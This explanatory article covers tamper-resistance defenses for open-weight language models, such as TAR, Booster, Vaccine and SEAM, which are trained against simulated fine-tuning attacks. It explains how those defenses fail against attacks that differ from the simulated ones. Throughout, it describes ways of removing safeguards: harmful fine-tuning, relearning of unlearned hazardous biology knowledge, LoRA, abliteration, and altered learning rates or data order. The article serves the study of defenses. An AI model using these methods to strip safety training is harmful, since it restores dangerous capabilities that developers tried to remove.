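# Defenses trained against a simulated attacker, and how they fail when the real attacker differs

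## What it means to train a defense against a simulated attacker

Defenses trained against a simulated attacker are safeguards that a developer builds into an AI model by attacking the model during training and adjusting it until the attack fails. Researchers have tried to use this method to make language models keep refusing dangerous requests after someone retrains them, to stop models from regaining deleted knowledge, and to make watermarks survive attempts to erase them. The *simulated attacker* is the attack, or set of attacks, that the developer runs during training. A real attacker may use a different attack. A *deviation* is any difference between the attack in a test and the attacks in training.

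A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for computing with them. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. People usually change it by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples and takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training. People fine-tune these open-weight models to handle medical notes or Icelandic, and the same procedure works with harmful examples.

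Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model on examples or ratings until it declines harmful requests. The underlying knowledge mostly remains. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge, such as expert knowledge about pathogens, so that a model persuaded to stop refusing would have little harmful information to give. Fine-tuning an unlearned model to bring the knowledge back is called a *relearning attack*. A watermark is a hidden signal in the images or text a model produces, or in the model itself, that a detector can use to show where something came from. The attacker tries to destroy the signal without spoiling the image.

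A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that these controls no longer work once the weights are public, and that a few steps of fine-tuning remove ordinary refusal training. The company also can't recall or patch downloaded copies. The attacker has the further advantage of moving second. As Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Few Steps Further*, the defender commits to one set of weights before release, and the attacker then studies those weights and decides how long to train.

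Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release. *Tamper resistance* is how well that protection survives changes to the weights or to the model's internal activations. Nobody expects it to survive every change. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to burglary ratings, in which a TL-15 safe is one that has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a defended model likewise needs to specify the tools and the time. The time corresponds to the *attack budget*, which is the steps, data, computation and number of tries the attacker gets.

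### The training problem

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote the problem in a general form. With the symbols slightly simplified, the defender looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{sim}}}\big[L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\big]\;+\;\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{use}}(\theta).$$

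Here *a* is an attack, a procedure that takes weights and returns altered weights, and 𝒜<sub>sim</sub> is the set of simulated attacks that training draws from. The safety loss is high when the model behaves unsafely *after* the attack. The second term is high when the model has lost ordinary usefulness before any attack, and the two λ's set how much each term counts. The second term is needed because a developer could get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise.

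Training then runs as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender copies the current model and attacks the copy, say by fine-tuning it on harmful text for a few dozen steps. In the outer loop, the defender measures the safety loss on the damaged copy and calculates how to change the *original* weights so that the loss after the same attack would be lower. The defender combines this change with the correction for usefulness, makes one small update to the original, discards the copy, and repeats the cycle with a newly drawn attack. Tracing exactly how each inner step depended on the starting weights takes a lot of computation, so practical methods approximate it.

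This kind of training is *bilevel*, meaning that the defender's objective depends on the result of the attacker's optimization. The two objectives don't have to be exact opposites. For example, the simulated attacker may minimize prediction error on harmful text, while the defender's outer loop scores whether the attacked copy still refuses.

Many defenses with similar aims are built differently. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen recent defenses against malicious fine-tuning by how each one represents the future attacker. Defenses in their "look-ahead" group simulate an attack, anywhere from one gradient step to a long run, and penalize the result. These are bilevel in the strict sense, although a single step involves little optimization. Another group trains the model to stay safe under the worst small disturbance of its weights or activations. This also counts as bilevel because the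 training contains an optimization, but the inner problem is a search within a small neighborhood and involves no fine-tuning. The boundary between the groups is not sharp, since their table lists AntiDote, which trains against generated patches to the weights, with the small disturbances, while their text describes it as a look-ahead method.

The remaining methods simulate no attacker. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise. SEAM trains the model so that improving on harmful data and improving on benign data move the weights in opposite directions. According to *TamperBench* (2026), SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later harmful fine-tuning also damages its general abilities. These methods serve here as a comparison group. If they break as often as the bilevel methods when an attack differs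 from what their developers had in mind, then simulating an attacker is not what makes a defense brittle.

Watermark training is often not bilevel. A common design jointly trains an encoder to hide a message in an image and a decoder to read it back, with a random distortion applied between them from a fixed list: compression, cropping, blur, or added noise. The formula above still fits, with *a* acting on the image instead of the weights. But the list stays the same whatever the encoder does, and nothing searches for the encoder's weak point, so the training only averages over fixed distortions. It becomes bilevel when the designer replaces the list with an eraser that trains against the current watermark.

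### Overfitting to the simulated attacker, as a gap

The formula rewards safety under the attacks in 𝒜<sub>sim</sub> and is silent about all others. *Overfitting to the simulated attack* means that the protection is much stronger against the simulated attacks than against other attacks of similar or lower cost. To put a number on it, let *s* be a safety score, for example the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model still declines (one minus the *attack success rate*). Let 𝒜<sub>wide</sub> contain the simulated attacks plus others. The gap is

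$$G(\theta)=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{sim}}} s(a(\theta))\;-\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{wide}}} s(a(\theta)).$$

The wider set might add other learning rates and data, LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights fixed), or abliteration (which edits out the internal direction associated with refusing). To use invented numbers, if a model still declines 90% of harmful requests after the worst simulated attack and 30% after the worst attack in the wider set, its gap is 60 points.

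Both minima must use the same attack budget. If attacks in the wider set run for 500 steps, the simulated kinds of attack should also run for 500 steps. Otherwise, the difference between the minima would combine the effect of different attacks with the effect of more steps.

A small gap does not by itself make a defense good. A model that declines 10% of requests after every attack has a gap of zero but is worse in every respect than the one in the example. The measured gap also tends to be too small, because nobody can run every attack in the wider set and the second minimum covers only the attacks the tester thought to try. Training and test are also mismatched in the two formulas, since training lowers an *average* over simulated attacks, while the attacker needs only one that works.

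Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) had already formalized this idea for image classifiers in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They subtract the loss under the attacks available in training (the "source") from the loss under the attacks used later (the "target"), and call the difference the threat model generalization gap. When the source includes all the target attacks, the gap cannot be positive, and good training results carry over apart from sampling error. When the target strictly contains the source, the loss can only stay the same or rise, and the definitions set no limit on how far. Dai and colleagues distinguish this gap from ordinary overfitting to the training data, where the attack stays the same and only the examples are new. The same distinction applies to language models. If a defended model resists the simulated attack on its training prompts but fails against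 the same attack on new prompts, it has overfit to the training prompts.

The comparison with image classifiers is inexact because an attacker can alter each picture differently, whereas an attack on weights produces a single altered model that must answer every prompt. This is why the minima above are taken over whole attacks.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers first trained defenses this way for image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) framed the defense as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the alteration, within a fixed limit per pixel, that raises the classifier's loss the most. The outer problem is to adjust the classifier to lower that loss. Because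 the inner search runs at every training step, researchers had a strong incentive to reduce its computation. The fastest version computes one gradient and changes every pixel by the full allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. A more careful version takes several smaller steps and brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, against the one-step attack. It classified 95.1% of pictures correctly under that attack but 0.0% under the multi-step attack. A network with no adversarial training got 3.5% under the multi-step attack, so the training gave no protection against it. The trained network also did better under the one-step attack than on clean pictures, where it got 90.3%, which was suspicious. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had traced this effect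 to the way the attack is built. The attack uses the true label to compute its changes, and a network can learn to infer the label from the regular pattern they leave.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a one-step attack can be enough to train on if its examples are varied. They kept the single step but started it from a random point within the allowed range instead of from the clean picture. This raised accuracy under a strong multi-step attack (50 steps, ten restarts) from 0.00% to 44.01%, and training took about 12 minutes either way. Their explanation is that the original attack changes each pixel by the full amount or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between.

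The repair was fragile, though. With a larger step size, accuracy fell back to 0.00%, and *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports that training with random starts also collapsed after about the 70th pass through the data. Wong and colleagues named this collapse *catastrophic overfitting*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a training run in which, around the 13th pass, accuracy jumps under the one-step attack and plunges under the multi-step attack, so a developer who tested only against the simulated one-step attack would have seen a sudden improvement.

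Training against a stronger, multi-step attack fixed this weakness, giving Mądry and colleagues 45.8% accuracy under multi-step attacks, but it did not cover other kinds of change. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR10 network against small changes spread over all pixels, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under them. Accuracy was 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between those changes and larger ones concentrated on fewer pixels, and 8.7% when the alternative was small rotations and shifts. Adding the alternative to the training in each case raised these figures to 61.1% and 65.7%. But an attacker who combined pixel changes with a slight rotation, a mixture absent from training, reduced the 65.7% to 56.0%.

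These numbers may not carry over to language models. The image attacker can make only small changes to each picture, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on a single picture, the results hardly varied, which is some reason to trust the inner loop. An attacker who holds a language model's weights is not limited to small changes.

### Other reasons a defense can fail

Overfitting to its simulated attacker is one reason a defense might break in a test. There are at least three others, and they require different remedies.

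A defense may fail because the simulated attack was the right kind but too short. A developer who simulates a few dozen fine-tuning steps learns little about step 2,000, and the attacker can always run more steps than the developer simulated. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which applies the same kind of training to image protection in diffusion models, found that longer simulated attacks matched the direction of a real attack's later updates better than short ones. If the simulation was too short, the same attack breaks the defense when run for longer, and a longer simulation should at least postpone the failure. The definition of the gap excludes this case by holding the budget equal.

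A defense may also only obstruct gradients. Most attacks follow the local slope of a loss, and training can make that slope unreliable without removing the weakness behind it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training an image classifier against a one-step attack has two very different solutions. In one, no small change to a picture does much harm. In the other, harmful changes remain, but the loss curves so sharply around each picture that a single gradient points the wrong way. The paper reports signs of the second solution in a large image classifier trained this way. A one-step attack computed on the classifier itself caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, while one computed on an undefended network and copied across caused errors on 36.3%. If the classifier's gradients were reliable, the attack computed on it should have been at least as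 effective as the copied one.

This explanation overlaps with overfitting, since an obstructed model can also show a large gap. But an overfitted defense may provide real, if narrow, protection, whereas an obstructed model still has the weakness and the search for it has stalled. Obstruction can also arise without a simulated attacker. Zloczower and colleagues describe how a released language model might sit in a nearly flat region of the harmful loss, where fine-tuning makes little progress until it reaches a steeper region. They offer this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that every such defense works that way.

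Finally, the defense may never have worked, even against the simulated attacker. Qi and colleagues reran published attacks on two released defenses, and both failed when only the random seed of the fine-tuning changed. Reshuffling the data in this way barely changes the attack. When a rerun of a *simulated* attack succeeds, the first minimum in the gap is already low and the gap is close to zero. There is then no overfitting to explain, because the defense was already weak against the simulated attack and the original test was too weak to show it.

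## How the simulated attack enters the training objective

The general formula for training against a simulated attack does not specify which attacks to sample, how long they run, what counts as safe behavior afterwards, or how the defender's update accounts for the result. The developer has to choose all of these, and the choices vary widely across published defenses. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues built on the formula, is the clearest example because it simulates a whole fine-tuning run at every update. In a talk, they described it as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs.

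### One update of TAR

The biosecurity version of TAR starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and is meant to stop the model from regaining expert biology knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this knowledge with multiple-choice questions, as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons.

Before any simulated attack, the developer installs an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues used one they call random mapping, which gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed random vector and trains the model until its internal activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors. The model also trains normally on harmless text to preserve its other abilities. This safeguard doesn't resist fine-tuning by itself, but without it, the finished model answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly before anyone attacked it, compared with 28.1%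 with it and 25% for guessing. A likely reason is that the rest of the training objective measures only attacked copies of the model, so little in it lowers the knowledge of the model the developer releases.

The developer then runs the inner and outer loops 750 times, filling them in as follows:

1. Draw one of six attacks at random and fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps with that attack's data and settings.
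2. At regular points along the way, for example after every fourth step, score the copy on hazardous text that the attack did not train on.
3. Calculate how small changes to the weights would improve each score, and average the results. This gives the tamper-resistance gradient.
4. Add a second gradient for ordinary usefulness, in fixed proportions, and update the original weights.

Scoring along the path mainly saves computation. A 64-step attack contains a 4-step attack, an 8-step attack and so on. Running those sixteen attacks separately would take 544 fine-tuning steps per update instead of 64. Even with the shortcut, 750 updates require 48,000 steps of simulated attack. The sixteen scores share a learning rate and a sequence of examples, so they vary much less than scores from sixteen separate attacks would.

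The usefulness term combines the model's prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for moving its activations away from those of the model after random mapping. In the biosecurity version, the tamper-resistance gradient has four times the weight of the usefulness gradient. The defense lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### Why entropy worked better than the attacker's own loss

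An attacker who fine-tunes a language model lowers its *cross-entropy*, which at each position in a text is −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The obvious goal for the defender is to raise cross-entropy on the attacked copy. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) used this goal in MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), the method TAR descends from.

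When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this goal in TAR, the attacker's loss shot up during the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so that by the later steps the copy had recovered. They replaced it with *entropy*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{V}p_i\log p_i .$$

Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Training toward this goal eventually kept the copy's predictions close to uniform at every step of the attack.

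A copy with maximum entropy always has a high attacker's loss, because it gives every token probability 1/*V* and the cross-entropy is therefore log *V* whichever token comes next. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is about 11.76. The converse is false, since a copy can have a high attacker's loss with almost no entropy by putting nearly all its probability on one wrong token.

Tamirisa and colleagues present the difference as an empirical finding. They aim to keep the attacker's loss flat at a high level, rather than raise only its starting point, and they do not prove that entropy must achieve this. Cross-entropy's lack of an upper limit can't fully explain the difference, because the comparison used a capped version. Without a cap, enormous losses at the early steps could outweigh small ones later in the average.

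Henderson and colleagues found a problem in their two-class setting that suggests a better explanation. A classifier trained to maximize its error can swap the two labels. It then gets every answer wrong but still has all the information needed to get them right, so an attacker only has to swap the labels back. (MLAC includes a correction step that removes the benefit of swapping.) Similarly, a language model that reliably avoids the right token must internally compute which token is right, and a few steps of fine-tuning could plausibly undo the avoidance. Evenly spread predictions contain no information about which token is right, so if a copy still produces them after 64 steps, the attack has restored nothing usable at the output.

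Entropy would be a poor goal for a model that should refuse harmful requests, because a refusal has to be coherent text. For the refusal version of their method, Tamirisa and colleagues instead scored the attacked copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that falls as one answer, here a refusal, becomes more likely relative to another. They note that this does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. They also trained this version for only 100 updates.

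### What the six attackers have in common

The six biosecurity attacks combine three choices of data with two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004, which control how far each step moves the weights. Two fine-tune on biology text filtered from the Pile, a large public text collection. Two use a separate set of biology texts. The other two begin with harmless text and switch to the hazardous Pile text at a random point, on average about two-thirds of the way through.

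All six otherwise use the same settings, each of which is an assumption about the attacker. They run for 64 steps with the AdamW optimizer, train all the weights, process 64 examples per step, and start at the full learning rate with no warmup.

Some of the assumptions could matter because they change how the attack updates the weights. AdamW scales the change to each weight using running averages of recent gradients, which contain very little at the start, so the first few steps behave differently from later ones. Warmup, which begins with a tiny learning rate and increases it gradually, alters those same steps. Training all the weights can move the model in any direction, while LoRA restricts the change to a small family of directions that the simulated attacks may rarely have explored. Batch size affects how noisy each step is. These mechanisms don't show that TAR depends on any particular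 setting, but Tamirisa and colleagues varied most of these settings in their tests and found that protection was uneven against LoRA and some unfamiliar learning rates.

### A toy example with one weight

An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, makes two kinds of dependence easy to see. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its harmful loss is

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)=\tfrac12 h\theta^2 .$$

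The model has fully learned the harmful behavior at θ = 0, and *h* sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The attacker uses plain gradient descent with step size α. The slope is *h*θ, so each step replaces θ with θ − α*h*θ, and after *k* steps

$$\theta_k=(1-\alpha h)^k\,\theta_0 .$$

Suppose first that training has made the loss very steep, with *h* = 150,000. An attacker with a step size of 0.00002 multiplies θ by −2 at every step, so the weight overshoots zero each time and after ten steps is 1,024 times as far from zero as it began. With a step size of 0.00004 the factor is −5 and the attack fails even faster. These are TAR's two learning rates, and a defender who simulated both would conclude that the model was safe. But an attacker who lowers the step size to 0.000005 multiplies θ by 0.25 at every step, which brings it to less than a millionth of its starting distance from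 zero in ten steps. Any step size below 2/*h*, about 0.000013, eventually succeeds. Simulating a longer attack at the original step sizes would not reveal the problem, because θ would only move further from zero.

If the loss is shallow, with α*h* = 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance. After 64 steps, θ is still at 53% of its starting value and the harmful loss is at 28%. After 500 steps, θ is at 0.7%. This defense depends on the attack being short, so the attacker can defeat it by taking more steps. A step size ten times as large also works, leaving about 0.1% of θ after 64 steps.

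Smaller steps defeat the steep model, while larger or more numerous steps defeat the shallow one. A tester who tried only more aggressive attacks would therefore never find the steep model's weakness. The steep model has overfit to its simulated attacker, since an attack that takes no more computation than the simulated one succeeds. The 500-step attack on the shallow model shows only that the simulation was too short.

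The example is much simpler than real training. AdamW would not diverge on the steep loss in this way, because it rescales its steps to move θ by roughly the learning rate regardless of *h*. A real model also has billions of weights, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The numbers illustrate a failure that could happen, but they are not evidence that TAR fails this way.

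### What a first-order gradient leaves out

TAR's defender has to improve the attacked weights by changing the starting weights. Write θ′ for the weights after the attack. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta')=J^{\top}\,\nabla L(\theta'),\qquad J=\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta}.$$

The Jacobian matrix *J* records how each final weight would respond to a change in each starting weight. For a model with eight billion weights, it is too large to store, and even multiplying it by a single vector means working back through all 64 attack steps.

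TAR avoids this with a *first-order approximation*. It writes θ′ as θ plus a displacement and treats the displacement as a constant, as if the attack would move the weights by the same amount from any nearby starting point. *J* then becomes the identity matrix and drops out, so the defender calculates the gradient at the damaged copy and applies it, unchanged, to the original.

In the toy example, *J* is the number (1 − α*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the approximation replaces it with 1. For the shallow loss, *J* is 0.53 after 64 steps, so the approximate gradient is almost twice as large as it should be. After 500 steps it is about 150 times too large. With the steep loss and a step size of 0.00002, *J* is negative after any odd number of steps, so the approximate gradient has the wrong sign.

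When the model has many weights, the first-order approximation can distort the direction of the update as well as its size. In directions where the harmful loss has high curvature (but not so high that the attack overshoots), fine-tuning quickly erases the defender's changes. Changes in flatter directions last longer. The exact gradient largely discounts changes that the attack would erase, but the first-order gradient counts them in full, so part of each update can go into protection that the simulated attack undoes.

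*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) puts a bound on this error. The analysis assumes that the simulated attack and the real one use plain gradient descent, the same data and the same learning rate η, and differ only in their number of steps. If the simulated attack is no longer than the real one, the relative error of the first-order gradient is at most

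$$\eta\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

*T*<sub>train</sub> and *T*<sub>test</sub> are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, *M*<sub>−</sub> and *M*<sub>+</sub> limit how sharply the attacker's and the defender's losses curve, and *G* limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The part with the difference in lengths vanishes when the two attacks are equally long. The part with *T*<sub>test</sub> alone comes from the missing Jacobian, remains even then, and grows with the length of the real attack. Longer simulations therefore tighten the bound but don't make the gradient exact.

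The bound holds only for small learning rates, and long attacks make that condition harder to meet. If both attacks on the shallow toy loss run for 64 steps, the leading term is 0.64 and the true relative error is 0.90. At 500 steps, the leading term is 5 and the true error is about 150. The bound is a reasonable argument for simulating longer attacks, but it is of little use for judging how good the gradient is once an attack has run for hundreds of steps.

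The same paper uses the result to justify PATCHER, a training method that needs less computation. The developer runs a many-step attack once and records the total displacement it causes in the weights. For each of the next several defense updates, the developer adds that displacement to the current weights and trains the shifted model to give safe answers. TAR treats the displacement as constant when calculating one update, and PATCHER extends this approximation by keeping it constant for several. According to the analysis, this reuse adds error only in a term proportional to η², provided the attack length and the number of reuses stay fixed. The developer can use the saved computation to simulate longer attacks.

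### Four ways to represent the attacker

TAR's 64-step run is at one end of a range. Zloczower and colleagues sorted defenses into groups that correspond to four templates for the loss. All four contain an alignment loss *L*<sub>align</sub>, which combines refusing harmful requests with ordinary usefulness. They differ in what they add to this loss or how they change the weights inside it.

| Template | Objective | Condition that training imposes |
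|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{use}}(\theta)$ | Good behavior persists under every disturbance δ in a bounded set Δ |
| Information removal | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | Activations on harmful text contain little usable information |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta')$ | The weights θ′ after a simulated attack have a chosen property |
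| Coupling | $L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Learning harmful answers damages ordinary abilities |

TAR and MLAC are look-ahead defenses. Henderson and colleagues developed MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small text model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep identifying each person's profession but be hard to retrain to identify gender. At each update, MLAC draws a fine-tuning procedure from a set that they describe as a proxy for the real attacker's options. It runs the procedure for *K* steps, averages the harmful loss over those steps, and changes the defended weights to raise that average while keeping the profession task accurate.

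MLAC's training also adjusts the attacker's learning rate and initial output layer to make the attack more successful. On the steep toy loss, training would shrink the attacker's step size if the attack diverged, whereas TAR's two learning rates are fixed. MLAC's attacker still has a single learning rate, tuned to work well over *K* steps.

When *K* is zero and the correction for swapped labels is off, MLAC reduces to an older method called adversarial censoring, which removes information from the current model without simulating any fine-tuning. In the biography experiment, adversarial censoring had no visible effect on later fine-tuning. When MLAC simulated sixteen steps, the attacker did only about as well as someone starting from a randomly initialized model, even with up to 1,000 fine-tuning steps and 50 tries at choosing settings. This is good evidence that the simulation itself helped,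 at least for one tiny model and a two-way classification. MLAC was harder to apply to language models. Tamirisa and colleagues found that its training diverged under a variety of settings, and they capped the cross-entropy to improve it.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reduced the look-ahead to a single step. Their objective is

$$L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

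The bracketed term is how much one harmful fine-tuning step of fixed length α would lower the harmful loss. For a short step, this is approximately α times the steepness of that loss, so Booster trains the model toward weights where the loss is nearly flat and harmful fine-tuning lowers it slowly. Each update takes three passes through the model: one on refusals, one on harmful answers, and one on harmful answers again after the simulated step.

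Booster also ignores how the simulated step depends on the starting weights, but this matters less than in TAR. Because the step has a fixed length, a change in the starting weights can change only its direction, and a slight deviation from the steepest direction barely affects the loss after a short step. The omitted part of the gradient is therefore of order α², while the part Booster keeps is of order α. This advantage weakens where the slope is close to zero, because a tiny change in the weights can then change the step's direction greatly, and Booster's training moves the model toward such places.

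*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same update as Booster, though it was designed to flatten the harmful loss within a small ball around the released weights, not to simulate fine-tuning. It estimates the lowest harmful loss in the ball by taking one normalized step. Its update would match Booster's if the weight on flatness were constant, but Antibody adjusts that weight and sets it to zero when refusal training alone is already flattening the loss enough. Simulating a single fine-tuning step can therefore be the same calculation as applying a small bounded disturbance to the weights. The look-ahead and robust-basin templates differ substantially only when the simulated attack takes many steps.

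Vaccine is the plainest robust-basin defense. Its developers observed that fine-tuning on data with a larger share of harmful examples moved the model's internal activations on refusal examples further from where they had been, and they suspected that this drift was what broke the refusals. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, therefore trained a model to keep refusing while a disturbance shifts its activations:

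$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;\epsilon).$$

The disturbance ε is a set of vectors, one added to the output of each layer, and ρ limits its total size. The first pass through the model uses a linear approximation to calculate, in one step, which disturbance would do the most damage. The second pass applies that disturbance and updates the weights. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, because storing disturbances for all of them uses a lot of GPU memory.

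Vaccine needs only harmful requests paired with refusals, not harmful answers, so the developer doesn't have to guess what text the attacker will train on, but does have to guess how far fine-tuning will move the activations. Training looks for the worst small disturbance to the activations, in any direction. TAR's simulated attacks can move the model much further, but only along paths that its six combinations of data and learning rate produce. Vaccine's search is also only as good as its linear approximation. It has the same form as the one-step attack on image classifiers, which proved unreliable as an inner loop for training them.

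The limit on distance made more sense in the setting Vaccine and Booster were designed for, where customers upload examples and the company does the fine-tuning. The company chooses the learning rate and the number of steps in that setting, but the attacker chooses them once the weights are public.

A developer can also train the attacker instead of writing it by hand. *AntiDote*, by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, trains an auxiliary network that takes the model's activations as input and produces a LoRA patch intended to make the model behave harmfully. Training alternates between improving this network and teaching the model to withstand its patches. The attack can therefore change as the defense changes, and the developer does not need to run a new fine-tuning attack at every update. But the simulated attacks are limited to patches that the network can produce. If the network learns poorly, the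 model trains only against weak attacks, and the developer may mistake its resistance to them for a successful defense.

RepNoise, an information-removal defense, raises the current model's loss on harmful data and adds noise to its activations, on the assumption that a model altered this way will also be slow to relearn harmful behavior.

SEAM, a coupling defense, relies on the angle between two gradients. Let *g*<sub>a</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and *g*<sub>b</sub> the gradient on benign data. When an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the benign loss changes by approximately

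$$-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b=-\eta\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos(g_a,g_b).$$

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) adds to the training loss the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and benign losses, so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. When the cosine is negative, an attacker's step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss, and the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. A second term raises the harmful loss at the start, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model's ordinary abilities. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the second term from ruining the model before release.

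Training on the cosine requires second derivatives, because the cosine is computed from gradients. SEAM estimates them by recalculating each gradient at slightly shifted weights and comparing it with the original. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to the shift, apart from smaller terms, but too small a shift causes numerical problems. SEAM thus keeps some curvature information that TAR discards. This is feasible because SEAM examines one point instead of a 64-step path.

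SEAM's objective contains no attack length, and the learning rate in its training is the defender's. It still assumes that the developer has harmful examples resembling the attacker's, and that the attacker steps straight down the harmful gradient. AdamW rescales that step weight by weight, so if the two gradients oppose each other only partly, an AdamW step may do less damage than the formula predicts, or none. Training also sets the angle between the gradients only at the weights it visits, the last of which are the released model's. The attacker's first step moves the model away from those weights, and the objective does not constrain the angle after that.

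## Experiments that change the attacks simulated in training

A developer can measure how much a defense depends on its simulated attacker by training it twice, with different simulated attackers, and then attacking both models in the same way. If nothing else changed, any difference between the two models comes from the training attacks. TAR and PATCHER both report experiments of this kind. Both also report attacks on the finished models with settings that were not simulated in training. Those results are weaker evidence that a defense depends on its simulated attacker, because a new setting can make an attack stronger against any model, defended or not.

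### TAR with all six simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity version of TAR, each with three random seeds. Afterwards, the model answered 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly on average. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model gets 70.5%. LLMU and RMU, two unlearning methods that don't simulate an attacker, scored 61.3% and 64.9% after being attacked. In chemistry and cybersecurity, with 24 attacks each, TAR averaged 27.1% and 28.6%, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended models.

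LLMU and RMU are weak baselines because neither trains the model to resist fine-tuning. A better comparison is TAR's own first stage, random mapping. With that stage alone, accuracy was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. The simulated attacks therefore account for about 26 points of protection. They also lowered general knowledge by 5 points, on top of the 7.6 points lost to random mapping.

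When the protection withstood an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they note that an honest user whose data happened to include hazardous biology would also get a damaged model. Fine-tuning on clean data did not cause this damage. Training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

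The refusal version was much weaker. After five attacks, it fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before any attack, it was less safe than the ordinary model, fulfilling 31.4% of harmful requests compared with 14.7%.

### Leaving one kind of attack out

Early versions of TAR did not simulate the two attacks that switch from harmless to hazardous text, and attacks of this kind broke those versions. Tamirisa and colleagues then added both attacks to the training and compared the results with and without them.

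| Test attacks | Accuracy when training left the attack out | Accuracy when training included it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text, then hazardous text (2 attacks) | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| The other 24 attacks | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |

The middle row follows from the other two by arithmetic.

When the attack was not simulated in training, it raised the model's score about three-quarters of the way from guessing to the undefended score. It used the same 500 steps, optimizer and learning rates as the other tests, so an attacker needed only to change the order of the data. This is close to a textbook case of overfitting to the simulated attack.

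The middle row is more favorable to TAR. The other 24 results improved by about 8 points, which suggests that adding an attack to training also helps against other attacks. Making the tamper-resistance term four times as heavy improved the average by only 4.7 points and reduced general knowledge by 7.8 points. Tamirisa and colleagues do not report repeating the defense training itself, so some of the 8 points could be chance.

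The paper's appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of the order of the data in the test attack. In one, the harmless text comes first, as it does in training. In the other, the attack uses hazardous text for the first 40% of the steps and harmless text for the rest. If the second description is correct, training on one order protected against the reverse order, and the protection generalized further than the table suggests.

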